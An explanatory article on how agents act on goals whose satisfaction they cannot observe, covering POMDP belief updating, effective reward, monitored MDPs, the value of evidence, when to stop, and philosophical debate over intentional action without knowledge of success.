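# Unobservable goals: how agents act on values whose satisfaction they cannot see or verify

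## Background: goals, hidden states and indirect evidence

An unobservable goal is a goal whose satisfaction the agent that holds it does not directly observe. The agent could check some of these goals with effort, but there will never be any evidence about others. Such goals are common in ordinary life. People write wills, give to distant charities and advise friends who then move away, and they usually never learn the results. Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards) have all asked how such goals can guide action.

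Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If the donation works, a person she has never met does not die of malaria. Alice does not see this when it happens and may never see it.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives a second case. A person hopes that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. The person hoping may never find out whether this is true. The hope is still about the missing person's life, so a comforting but false report would not fulfil it.

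The third comes from Bill Hibbard (2012), who in *Model-based Utility Functions* describes his dogs, which are out of his sight as he writes. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model of the house, though he built that model from what he has seen and heard.

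The cases differ in how easy it is to get evidence. Hibbard can walk to the kitchen and check, Alice would need a researcher on another continent, and the friend of the missing person may have nowhere to look. But each has a definite preference about how the world is and at least some grounds for thinking one answer more likely than another. Most of the formal theory starts from these two things.

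### Agents, histories and expected utility

An agent, in this theory, is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. The state of the environment is its full condition at a given moment, including everything the agent cannot see, and an observation is the information the agent receives. Hibbard uses a standard framework in which time runs in steps. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, ...). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have.

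Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. When the agent does not know which outcome it has got, or will get, it can take the average of the utilities, weighting each by its probability. That average is the expected utility. Hibbard writes it for hidden states as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the agent's model of the environment, z is one possible sequence of hidden states in that model, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence given the history. If only one yes-or-no fact matters, the sum reduces to two terms. Suppose that contented dogs are worth 1 to Hibbard and distressed dogs 0, and that silence from the kitchen makes contentment 95 per cent likely. The expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Hibbard can calculate this without checking on the dogs, even though he does not know whether their actual condition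 is worth 1 or 0.

The dogs' contentment is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in an agent's model of the world that the agent infers rather than observes. Wentworth points out that most of what people think about is latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. Even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Inference can be uncertain even when the thing is neither distant nor small, since a smiling face in plain view may be a rictus grin. People's values are mostly about these inferred things, some of which may not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example.

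### Partially observable decision processes

The usual mathematical setting for choice with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace it back to work by Åström in 1965. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected the model, by then familiar in operations research, with work on planning in artificial intelligence. Their version has six parts:

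- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent can see the state, the last two parts are unnecessary and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. Rewards spread utility over time. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less by a fixed factor per step.

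Since the agent cannot see the state, it needs something else to base its choices on. The obvious candidate is the most probable state, but Kaelbling and colleagues reject this, because an agent that is lost should behave differently from one that is nearly sure where it is. Their answer is the belief: the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given its history. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the agent can forget the history and keep the belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

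b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. If the agent runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. At the start the agent knows only that it is not at the goal, so it assigns probability one third to each of the other cells, and then it moves east.

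| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Belief after a second move east, goal still not seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the second row, the agent can be in cell 2 only if it began in cell 1 and the move worked, which has probability 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3. The agent then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the remaining figures by their total, 0.667, gives the third row. After one more move, again without seeing the goal, the agent is fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although its observations do not distinguish that cell from two others. Hibbard's inference from a silent kitchen has the same form. Not hearing the dogs is an observation,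 and it is evidence that nothing is wrong because barking or whining would have been more likely if something were.

The agent can compute the expected reward of an action from the belief alone, as Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), without needing to see the reward afterwards. Writers differ on whether the agent sees the reward. Kosoy takes the classical POMDP to have visible rewards and explicitly drops that condition. The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* by Poole and Mackworth (2023) does not assume that the agent observes the reward directly.

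An agent can also see the whole state and still not know the reward. Kosoy imagines a robot that has to sort balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and others solid silver, and the robot sees the colour, size and position of each one. It does not know which metal is heavier, so seeing a gold ball in the left-hand bin does not tell it whether the ball belongs there, though a simple experiment would.

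In a recent family of models called monitored MDPs, the agent cannot always see its reward. A separate process, the monitor, either shows the agent the true reward or returns a blank, a setup that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study in *Beyond Optimism*. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with the older POMDP model, which hides the state rather than the reward. A blank does not mean that the reward is zero. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, explain this with a human supervisor who gives an agent its rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer receives rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

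### How evidence fails

"Unobservable" covers situations that call for quite different responses. In the mildest, the agent's evidence is merely noisy. In a puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can listen, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. Repeated listening therefore overcomes noise, but more noise requires more listening. With their reward for the prize and their penalties for listening and for opening the tiger's door, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy to 0.65, the required margin rose from two to five.

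An agent may also have to give up some reward to get accurate evidence. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent receives a coin's value whenever it collects one, but it sees that value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Before the agent knows which coin is larger, it has a reason to push the button. Once it knows, its best policy is to collect the larger coin without pushing the button, even though it never sees the reward. Asking people for their judgment has a similar drawback, and Kosoy mentions agents that have to ration their questions to humans.

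Delay is a third problem. Poole and Mackworth note that an agent may find out what an action was worth only in retrospect. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that suggests one product after another to a customer. The shop makes its profit only when the customer checks out, and until then it has little evidence except the contents of the shopping cart. A delay of decades is more serious than a short one like this, because the agent may have to make all its decisions before the first result comes in.

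Sometimes checking a thing destroys it. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Clippy works levers on the outside of a closed box, and the levers move manipulators inside that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. Mice in the box also wreak havoc. Sounds from the box give Clippy hints about what is happening, but not certainty. Clippy could look through a shuttered window, but opening the shutter makes the manipulators thrash about and ruin whatever they have shaped. It can sacrifice a few batches to learn which lever movements work, but it has to leave the shutter closed for the paperclips it means to keep. It can only infer that the same movements worked for those, just as someone who tests a box of matches by striking a few can only infer that the rest will light.

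An outcome may also occur after the agent has ceased to exist. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save the person it protects from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. Blocking them may be the right thing to do, since it may give the person time to escape. The robot could gather evidence beforehand, such as whether its casing stops bullets, but it will not be there to see whether the person got away.

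Finally, evidence may be absent even in principle. Suppose Alice valued the well-being of the Flying Spaghetti Monster (the mock deity of a satirical religion), and the world behaved exactly the same whether or not the monster existed or was content. Kosoy uses this case to explain a small formal example with two hypotheses about the rewards. Both predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so no amount of experience could favour either one, yet they recommend opposite actions.

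This last case marks the most important boundary in the subject, between testable and untestable goals. An unobservable goal is testable if some experiment available to the agent would give evidence about it, and untestable otherwise. Noise, expense and delay leave a goal testable as long as the agent has the resources to run the experiment and can wait for the result. A destructive check also leaves it testable if the agent can try its method on other specimens. The bodyguard's goal is harder to classify. It is testable insofar as rehearsals give evidence about the outcome, but the bodyguard cannot test for differences that would appear only after its destruction, even though a bystander could see them. Kosoy also proved that a suitable experiment always exists for a precisely defined class of reward functions.

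Whether a goal is testable therefore depends on both the goal and the agent. Anyone who can get to the kitchen can test Hibbard's goal for his dogs. On Kosoy's account, Alice's goal is also testable, because the existence and well-being of people in Africa can be measured, however hard it would be for Alice to measure them. Whether the hope about the missing person is testable depends on what traces that person left, which the friend may not know.

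The literature on monitored MDPs makes a similar distinction. Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem solvable if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances, and unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. In their example, an agent can go left, up or right. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never see which. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem "hopeless" if no reward is ever observable. "Unsolvable" does not quite mean "untestable", though, because an agent that never sees the reward for one action might still have indirect evidence about it, if it had good reason to think that the action resembles others whose rewards it has seen.

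### What the subject is not

Not knowing whether the world meets one's goal is different from not knowing what one's goal is. Alice knows she wants someone to survive malaria. A person who cannot decide whether a long life matters more than an exciting one is unsure of the goal itself, and might still be unsure after learning every fact about both lives. The two kinds of uncertainty can look alike in a formal model. A modeller can treat an unknown reward function as one more hidden feature of the state, and Kosoy's general learning problem leaves both the workings of the world and the reward function unknown. The two differ in what would resolve them. The ball-sorting robot knows that its goal is to sort by weight, so a pair of scales would resolve its uncertainty.

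A goal is unobservable when the agent cannot find out whether the goal has been achieved. This differs from secrecy, which concerns what other people can find out about the agent's aims. A burglar hides his intentions but can see whether the safe has opened. Alice could announce her goal publicly and still not know whether anyone had survived because of her.

Readers who know some reinforcement learning are most likely to confuse unobservable rewards with sparse rewards, which are rare but visible. A person who buys a lottery ticket every week hardly ever wins but always finds out the result, and after enough tickets can estimate the odds fairly well. When rewards are unobservable, an agent that sees no reward after an action may have earned a large one, a small one or none. More feedback of other kinds need not help. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of their corridor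 in which every empty cell carries a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. The agent now receives an informative number at nearly every step, but it still cannot see what either coin is worth without pushing the button. If it starts with equally high estimates for both coins, it will settle for the small one because that one is nearer.

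## Choosing well without seeing the result

An agent can rank its options even if it never sees their results. It uses its probabilities for the hidden states to calculate the expected utility of each action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a health worker has to send a batch of vaccine to a remote clinic. She cannot tell by looking whether the batch has spoiled in storage, but the probability that it is intact is 0.8. An intact batch is worth 100 and a spoiled one 0. She could replace it with a batch she knows is intact, at a cost of 25. The clinic never reports back, so she will not learn whether the vaccine worked.

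Sending the batch is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Replacing it is worth 100 − 25 = 75. She should therefore send it, and she should send any batch whose probability of being intact exceeds 0.75. When that probability is 0.8, one in five of the batches she sends is useless, and she never finds out which.

Now suppose the crate carries a temperature tag that reads warm for 90 per cent of spoiled batches and 10 per cent of intact ones. The probability of a warm reading is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Intact batches contribute 0.08 of that, so the probability that the batch is intact after a warm reading is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.308. After a cool reading, it is 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.973.

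| Tag reading | Probability of reading | Probability intact | Value of sending | Value of replacing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.74 | 0.973 | 97.3 | 75 | Send |
| Warm | 0.26 | 0.308 | 30.8 | 75 | Replace |

If she reads the tag first and then makes the better choice, she can expect 0.74 × 97.3 + 0.26 × 75 = 91.5.

### Effective reward

The figures 97.3 and 30.8 in the table are effective rewards. The effective reward is the expected value of a hidden reward, given the agent's history:

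ER(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Here s is the hidden state, including anything about the batch that affects its worth, and h includes both the tag reading and the decision to send. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy defines this quantity for an agent that may be unsure both how the world works and what its reward function is. The agent cannot see R, but it can calculate ER at every step, so it could treat ER as its reward and use any planning method that needs a visible reward. This is safe only if a policy that scores well on ER also scores well on R.

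Kosoy states that the two expected scores are equal for every policy, and the proof is short. Take any policy π, and write P_π(h, s) for the probability that an agent following π has history h while the hidden state is s. Then

E_π[ER(h)] = Σ_h P_π(h) · Σ_s P(s | h) R(s)

= Σ_h Σ_s P_π(h, s) R(s)

= Σ_s P_π(s) R(s) = E_π[R(s)]

The first line is the definition. The second line multiplies the probability of a history by the probability of a state given that history to get the probability of both. The third line sums over histories. The average of the conditional averages is therefore the overall average, a result called the law of total expectation. If the health worker sends every batch whatever the tag reads, her effective rewards average 0.74 × 97.3 + 0.26 × 30.8 = 80, which is what sending was worth before there was a tag.

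We can check the better policy the same way. Out of 1,000 batches, 720 are intact, read cool and go to the clinic, for a total value of 72,000. Another 20 are spoiled but read cool, and are worth nothing. The other 260 read warm, and she replaces them, for 260 × 75 = 19,500. The total is 91,500, or 91.5 per batch. This count uses the true condition of every batch, which she never sees, and it agrees with the figure she calculated from her beliefs.

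The proof relies on the fact that P(s | h) does not depend on the policy π. A policy chooses actions from the history alone, so it can affect the hidden state only through actions that the history already records. Two policies that produce the same history must therefore leave the agent with the same belief about the hidden state. Otherwise the effective reward would vary with the policy and could not serve as a common standard for comparing policies.

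The equality holds at each time step, so it also holds for sums over time, including sums in which later rewards count for less by a fixed factor. No policy's expected utility changes, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The proof assumes a fixed prior and correct conditioning. A fixed prior means that the same probabilities are used to compute the effective reward and to score the policies. Correct conditioning means that the agent updates by Bayes' rule with an accurate model of how its observations arise. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same construction for POMDPs and admit that it looks strange, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, and therefore the true expected reward.

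This answer fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the tag has jammed on cool without the health worker knowing. She expects 97.3 from every batch and sends them all, but their true average is 80. She would gain nothing by forging a cool reading herself, because a correct update would ignore a reading she knew was unrelated to the batch. A bad prior does similar damage. If only half of all batches are intact and she has no tag, she keeps sending them and averages 50 when she could have averaged 75. The theorem guarantees only that effective and hidden rewards agree on average under her prior, which may itself be wrong.

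Evidence may correct an agent's bad prior about a testable goal, but not about an untestable one. The proof still applies to untestable goals because it does not require an experiment. In Kosoy's example with two hypotheses, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. No observation gives evidence about which is which, so the agent's choice always depends entirely on its prior. If the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely, both actions have an effective reward of 0.5, and it has no reason to prefer either. If it gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.6, the action that is better under that hypothesis has an effective reward of 0.6, and the agent should take it every time.

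Kosoy's bodyguard robot can reason in this way about what happens after its own destruction. Its model can include many states in which it no longer exists. These states all produce the same blank observation, but their rewards differ depending on whether the person escaped. The robot can compare the probabilities of these states before it steps in front of the bullets. Kosoy points out that allowing rewards that depend on unobservable differences between states means giving up any guarantee that the agent will learn to act well in the world it inhabits, and that calculating the best policy exactly is intractable.

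The equality does not extend to regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start. Different hidden goals can also have the same effective reward, which further limits what the equality can show.

### What evidence is worth

Reading the tag raises the value of the health worker's decision from 80 to 91.5, so the reading is worth 11.5 to her. With a perfect test, she could send the 80 per cent of batches that are intact and replace the rest. That would raise the value to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 = 95, so the test would be worth 15. The tag provides more than three quarters of the perfect test's value, even though it is wrong about one batch in ten.

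Evidence is valuable because it can change choices, so a tag she could read only after delivery would have no value for this choice. She would have a more accurate belief about the batch, but she would already have sent it. A late reading could still help with another decision, such as whether to send a second batch or move the refrigerator.

Evidence that arrives in time is still useless if it can't change the decision. A poor tag might read warm for 50 per cent of spoiled batches and 45 per cent of intact ones. A warm reading would then lower the probability that the batch is intact from 0.8 to about 0.783, and a cool reading would raise it to about 0.815. Both figures are above 0.75, so she would send the batch either way. The good tag would also be useless if replacement cost 70, because even after a warm reading, sending the batch would be worth 30.8 and replacing it would be worth 30.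 The value of evidence therefore depends on what the available actions cost as well as on how accurate the evidence is.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain the general pattern geometrically. The expected value of a fixed plan is a straight-line function of the agent's belief. The agent can pick the best plan at each belief, so the value of choosing well follows the upper edge of many straight lines, which can only bend upwards. The health worker's graph is flat at 75 until the probability of an intact batch reaches 0.75, then rises. The good tag moves her belief from 0.8 to either 0.308 or 0.973, on opposite sides of the bend. The probability-weighted average of the values at those two points is 91.5, well above the 80 at her starting belief. The poor tag leaves both possible beliefs on the same straight stretch, where the average is still exactly 80.

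In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a choice. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that remained unpublished in his lifetime, had already proved much the same thing, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces another early version of the argument to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof compares two quantities:

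max_a Σ_e P(e) · EU(a | e) ≤ Σ_e P(e) · max_a EU(a | e)

The left-hand side describes an agent that picks one action a without seeing the evidence e, and the right-hand side describes an agent that sees the evidence and then picks the best action given it. The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because an agent that sees the evidence can still take the action it would have chosen without it. In the vaccine case the two sides are 80 and 91.5.

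The argument assumes that the agent will update and choose correctly after learning the evidence, and that learning it will not change what the actions are worth. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which an agent does better not to look. In one, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography and can read a plot summary before choosing between them. The summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the reader should choose without it. A health worker would face the same problem if reading the tag meant opening the cold box and letting warm air in.

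In a stranger case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if nothing favoured either one, and has put a dollar in that box. A bystander who saw where the dollar went offers the person a note naming the box, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. A person who leaves the note unread can expect the full dollar, because their uninformed choice already matches the dollar's position. A person who reads it, and who judges each action by what it would cause, will take the box it names and can expect only 90 cents. Good's result requires the hidden state to be independent of how the agent would choose without the evidence, which is normally true of vaccine but seldom true of dealings with people who have predicted one's behaviour.

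Evidence may be uncertain. Suppose the health worker sees the tag in poor light and is only 80 per cent sure that it reads warm. She can weight the probability she would assign after each reading by her confidence in that reading. This gives 0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.973, or a probability of about 0.44 that the batch is intact, which is low enough to justify replacing it. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information still cannot have negative expected value when an agent updates in this way.

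The result is less secure for agents whose beliefs are imprecise. A health worker who could say only that the probability of an intact batch was between 0.7 and 0.9 would value sending it at anything from 70 to 90, and so could not rank sending it against an option worth 75. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under several plausible decision rules, although the argument depends on how they should plan a series of choices, which may be controversial. Ye adds in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the usual principle recommends free evidence over no evidence, but does not recommend more informative evidence over less informative evidence. An agent with precise probabilities can still calculate the value of each source of evidence, as with the perfect test and the tag.

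### Acting with no observations

An agent that receives no observations has to choose its sequence of actions in advance. It can still calculate the probability of each sequence of states that might follow, and from these the expected utility of the whole plan, as if the plan were a single action.

*Partially-Observable MDPs*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, gives an example of an agent trying to reach the top right corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The agent is equally likely to start on any of nine squares, cannot sense anything, and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. One plan is to go left five times, then up five times, then right five times. This can work from any starting square because the walls stop the agent. The left moves bring it to the left wall, the up moves bring it to the top left corner, and the right moves take it along the top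 row to the goal. The agent has a 77.5 per cent chance of reaching the goal, although it never learns where it is.

This plan shows that an agent can reduce its uncertainty without observing anything, if its actions lead from many possible situations to the same one. But the plan is slow, and its expected utility is only about 0.08. A better plan is to go left once, then repeatedly go up twice and right once. The move left protects the agent if it started in the bottom right-hand corner, directly below a square that ends the run with a loss. This plan reaches the goal 86.6 per cent of the time and has an expected utility of 0.38. It does better because it removes only the uncertainty that matters. Replacing a doubtful batch of vaccine works on the same principle, because the health worker can use the new batch without ever finding out whether the old one was sound.

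Finding the best plan can be hard even when an agent can score any given plan. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) classes planning without observations as undecidable when plans can be any length, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Small grids are manageable, but for larger problems an agent usually has to accept a good plan that may not be the best.

### When to stop

On the grid, the run ends when the agent enters the goal, even if the agent doesn't notice. Outside such puzzles, agents usually have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. A person disinfecting a well has to do this without seeing whether the water is safe, whereas a person looking for lost keys can stop when the keys turn up.

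The simplest version of the problem is deciding when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose the health worker can buy as many tags as she likes at 2 each, all with the same error rates and independent errors. If the first tag reads cool, she should stop and send the batch. A second tag could not change her decision, because even a warm reading would only bring the probability back to 0.8. A longer series would cost more on average than she could gain.

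If the first tag reads warm, she should buy a second, even though the second tag on its own is worth less than its price. It has a probability of 0.346 of reading cool, which would bring her back to 0.8 and make sending the batch worth 80, compared with 75 for replacing it. The second tag on its own is therefore worth 0.346 × 5, or about 1.73. But if she got back to 0.8, a third tag would be worth 11.5 to her, as the first one was. Buying a second tag, and then a third if the second reads cool, has an expected value of about 78.0 after paying for them, compared with 75 for replacing the batch immediately. Her best policy is to keep buying tags until the cool readings lead by one, when she sends the batch, or the warm readings lead by two, when she replaces it.

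Kaelbling and colleagues remark that good behaviour in a POMDP involves something like a calculation of the value of information, only more complex, and the second tag illustrates why. Its value lies mostly in the further choices that it makes possible. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the general rule, which for a finite set of states is

V(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

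V(b) is the value of acting as well as possible from belief b. The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages the values of the beliefs b′ that might follow, and γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step. The same formula applies to buying a tag and replacing a batch, with no separate term for actions that gather information.

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) considers an agent that can only stop or continue. Continuing incurs a running penalty, stopping incurs a final penalty that depends on the hidden state, and the agent decides based on its belief about that state. The beliefs at which it should stop form a convex set, meaning that if stopping is best at two beliefs, it is also best at any mixture of them. With only two hidden states, the agent therefore only needs to check whether its belief has crossed a threshold.

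Explicit stop actions also appear in active feature acquisition, where a program takes measurements of a case one at a time before classifying it, with a penalty for each measurement. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) explains that because these measurements do not alter the case, earning a high return goes together with reducing uncertainty. The survey warns that this need not hold in POMDPs generally. It does not hold for the health worker after two warm readings, when her best action is to replace the batch and stop asking about it, even though this does not reduce her uncertainty.

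It is harder to decide when to stop pursuing the goal itself. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, takes up a design in which an agent chooses its own goals and has a "done" action with which it declares the current one finished. The earlier version of the design assumed that the agent could see the state of the world, so that a direct test on the world could settle whether the goal had been met. An agent that sees only part of the world cannot apply such a test. Murphy replaces it with an internal estimate σ, between 0 and 1, of how far the goal is satisfied, which the agent computes from its memory, its latest action and its latest observation. The agent's reward becomes

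r̄ = (1 − d) r + d [σ r + (1 − σ) r_min]

Here r is the ordinary reward from the environment, d is 1 if the agent declares itself done and 0 if it carries on, and r_min is a penalty equal to the lowest possible reward. An agent that carries on receives r. An agent that stops receives a mixture of r and r_min, with more weight on r_min the less likely it is that the goal has been met. If σ is the correct probability, given the history, that the goal has been met, then r̄ is the effective reward for stopping.

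The four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates this if the goal is changed to finishing in cell 4, which looks just like cells 1 and 2. σ can then be the probability that the agent's belief assigns to cell 4. After two moves east without seeing the marked cell, σ is 0.736. If declaring the goal finished earns a reward of 1 when correct and a penalty of −10 when wrong, the expected reward for declaring at that point is 0.736 × 1 + 0.264 × (−10), or about −1.9. After four moves east, still without seeing the marked cell, σ is about 0.944 and the expected reward is about 0.38. The agent therefore has a reason to stop after four moves rather than two, even though it never sees any sign that it is in cell 4.

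Whether the agent should stop even then depends on what else it could do. Murphy distinguishes the value of completing one goal, ignoring everything afterwards, from the value of completing it and going on to others. Two actions may complete the present goal equally well, but if one leaves the agent stuck somewhere unproductive, the other is better only when later goals count. Counting later goals also gives the agent a reason not to pursue certainty for ever, since it could spend the time on its next goal. Murphy also suggests adding a term in training that discourages very short or endless pursuits, because without one the agent might declare itself done at every step or never.

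The scheme is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and everything in it depends on σ. An agent that overestimates satisfaction will stop early and may never receive an observation that corrects it. Murphy lists several possible sources of training targets for σ: a label supplied by the environment, an observable certificate of success, hindsight, or a calculation from the agent's belief when the agent already knows which states would satisfy the goal. If none of these is available, the agent has to learn about satisfaction from weaker and more indirect signals. It cannot use σ as its own target, because comparing an estimate only with itself gives the agent nothing to learn from.

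## Acting intentionally without knowing whether one is succeeding

Suppose the vaccine the health worker sends is intact and protects the patients at the clinic, as she wanted, but she never finds out. She chose well, because sending it had the higher expected utility. That doesn't settle whether she protected the patients intentionally, and philosophers of action disagree about cases like hers.

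### Anscombe's thesis and Davidson's counterexample

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a person does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. She argued that when someone acts intentionally, we can ask her why she is doing it and expect her to give a reason. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, gives the example of a man tapping his foot. If he is asked why and replies that he wasn't aware of it, he has no reason to give, and he wasn't tapping intentionally.

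Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation, much as they know where their limbs are. A person opening a window does not watch her hands to find out what she is doing. She knows that she is opening the window, not merely that she wants to or is trying to. The thesis therefore covers events in the world as well as states of mind, which is why unseen results are a problem for it.

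In Donald Davidson's counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible copies with carbon paper, which transfers the writing to the sheets below. He does not know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he is not confident that it is. Davidson held that if the man is making ten copies, he is certainly making them intentionally. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, quotes a second case of Davidson's, in which a man writes a will to provide for his children. He may doubt until he dies that it will work, but if it does, he is providing for them intentionally.

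Adapted slightly from Kneer's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. If the man is making ten copies, he is making them intentionally.
2. He does not believe with any confidence that he is making ten copies.
3. Nobody can know that they are doing something without believing it with confidence.
4. Therefore, the man can make ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is making them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of Anscombe has to reject one of them or change the story.

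### Knowing an action in progress

Michael Thompson and Will Small start from the fact that a person can be making ten copies before ten copies exist, just as she can be crossing a road even if a car hits her halfway. In *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, Kirley (2022) sets out their reading of the ordinary case, in which a man making ten carbon copies presses hard as he writes, then checks the sheets. If only six are legible, he removes those and writes on the remaining stack. On this reading, he knew all along that he was making ten copies and was unsure only whether one pass would be enough. Small points out that a faint bottom sheet would show him that he had not finished, rather than that he had failed.

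This reply works because the man can correct his mistakes. Kneer points out that it also depends on the verb. A pedestrian who turns back may still have been crossing the street, but a swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was not crossing the Channel. Stathopoulos uses "achievements" for things a person can be doing only if she will end up having done them, such as winning a race. If making ten copies is an achievement, the man cannot know he is doing it without knowing how it will turn out.

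Stathopoulos suggests that a defender of Anscombe could deny that people intentionally do something when they don't know whether they are succeeding. On this view, a runner intentionally runs as fast as she can, and she may win, but she does not intentionally win. Likewise, Davidson's father intentionally writes a careful will but does not intentionally provide for his children. This protects Anscombe's thesis, but it leaves out much of what people aim at when they act for the future.

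*Knowing What I Have Done* argues that knowing what one is doing must include knowing what one has done so far. Someone making carbon copies who cannot look under the top sheet lacks that knowledge and so, on this view, does not know what they are doing.

### Luck and know-how

Now suppose the man has only one attempt. Thompson and Small concede that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson compares his writing to buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Like the lottery player, he knows he will succeed only if what he is doing now is enough, but he does not know whether it is.

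Kirley objects that this confuses a surprising success with a fluke. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. She has a five-in-six chance of winning, so a win would hardly surprise her, but she would not have won intentionally. A nervous dancer may expect to get a difficult move wrong on stage even though she has done it in practice. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will have done it intentionally.

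Kirley attributes the difference to know-how. The dancer succeeds because she knows how to do the move, and she can know how without knowing that she knows how. A pianist who has not practised for a long time may try the *Moonlight Sonata* to find out whether she can still play it. If she plays it through, she has used an ability she doubted she had. A deaf pianist would have to wait for a friend to listen to a recording to learn whether she had succeeded, but she may have played just as skilfully.

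The copier uses the same technique he would use for two copies or five, and pressing hard is a sensible way to get ten. Kirley contrasts him with a chess player who remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate but forgets which. The player picks one arbitrarily and happens to be right. His choice is not clever, so he does not checkmate his opponent intentionally.

Kirley's examples show that an agent's doubt about succeeding does not make the success a matter of luck. They do not settle Davidson's case, because Davidson did not say how good the man is at making copies. If he could press hard enough to mark all ten sheets only by a freak effort he could not repeat, his success would look much more like a fluke.

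### Knowledge without confidence

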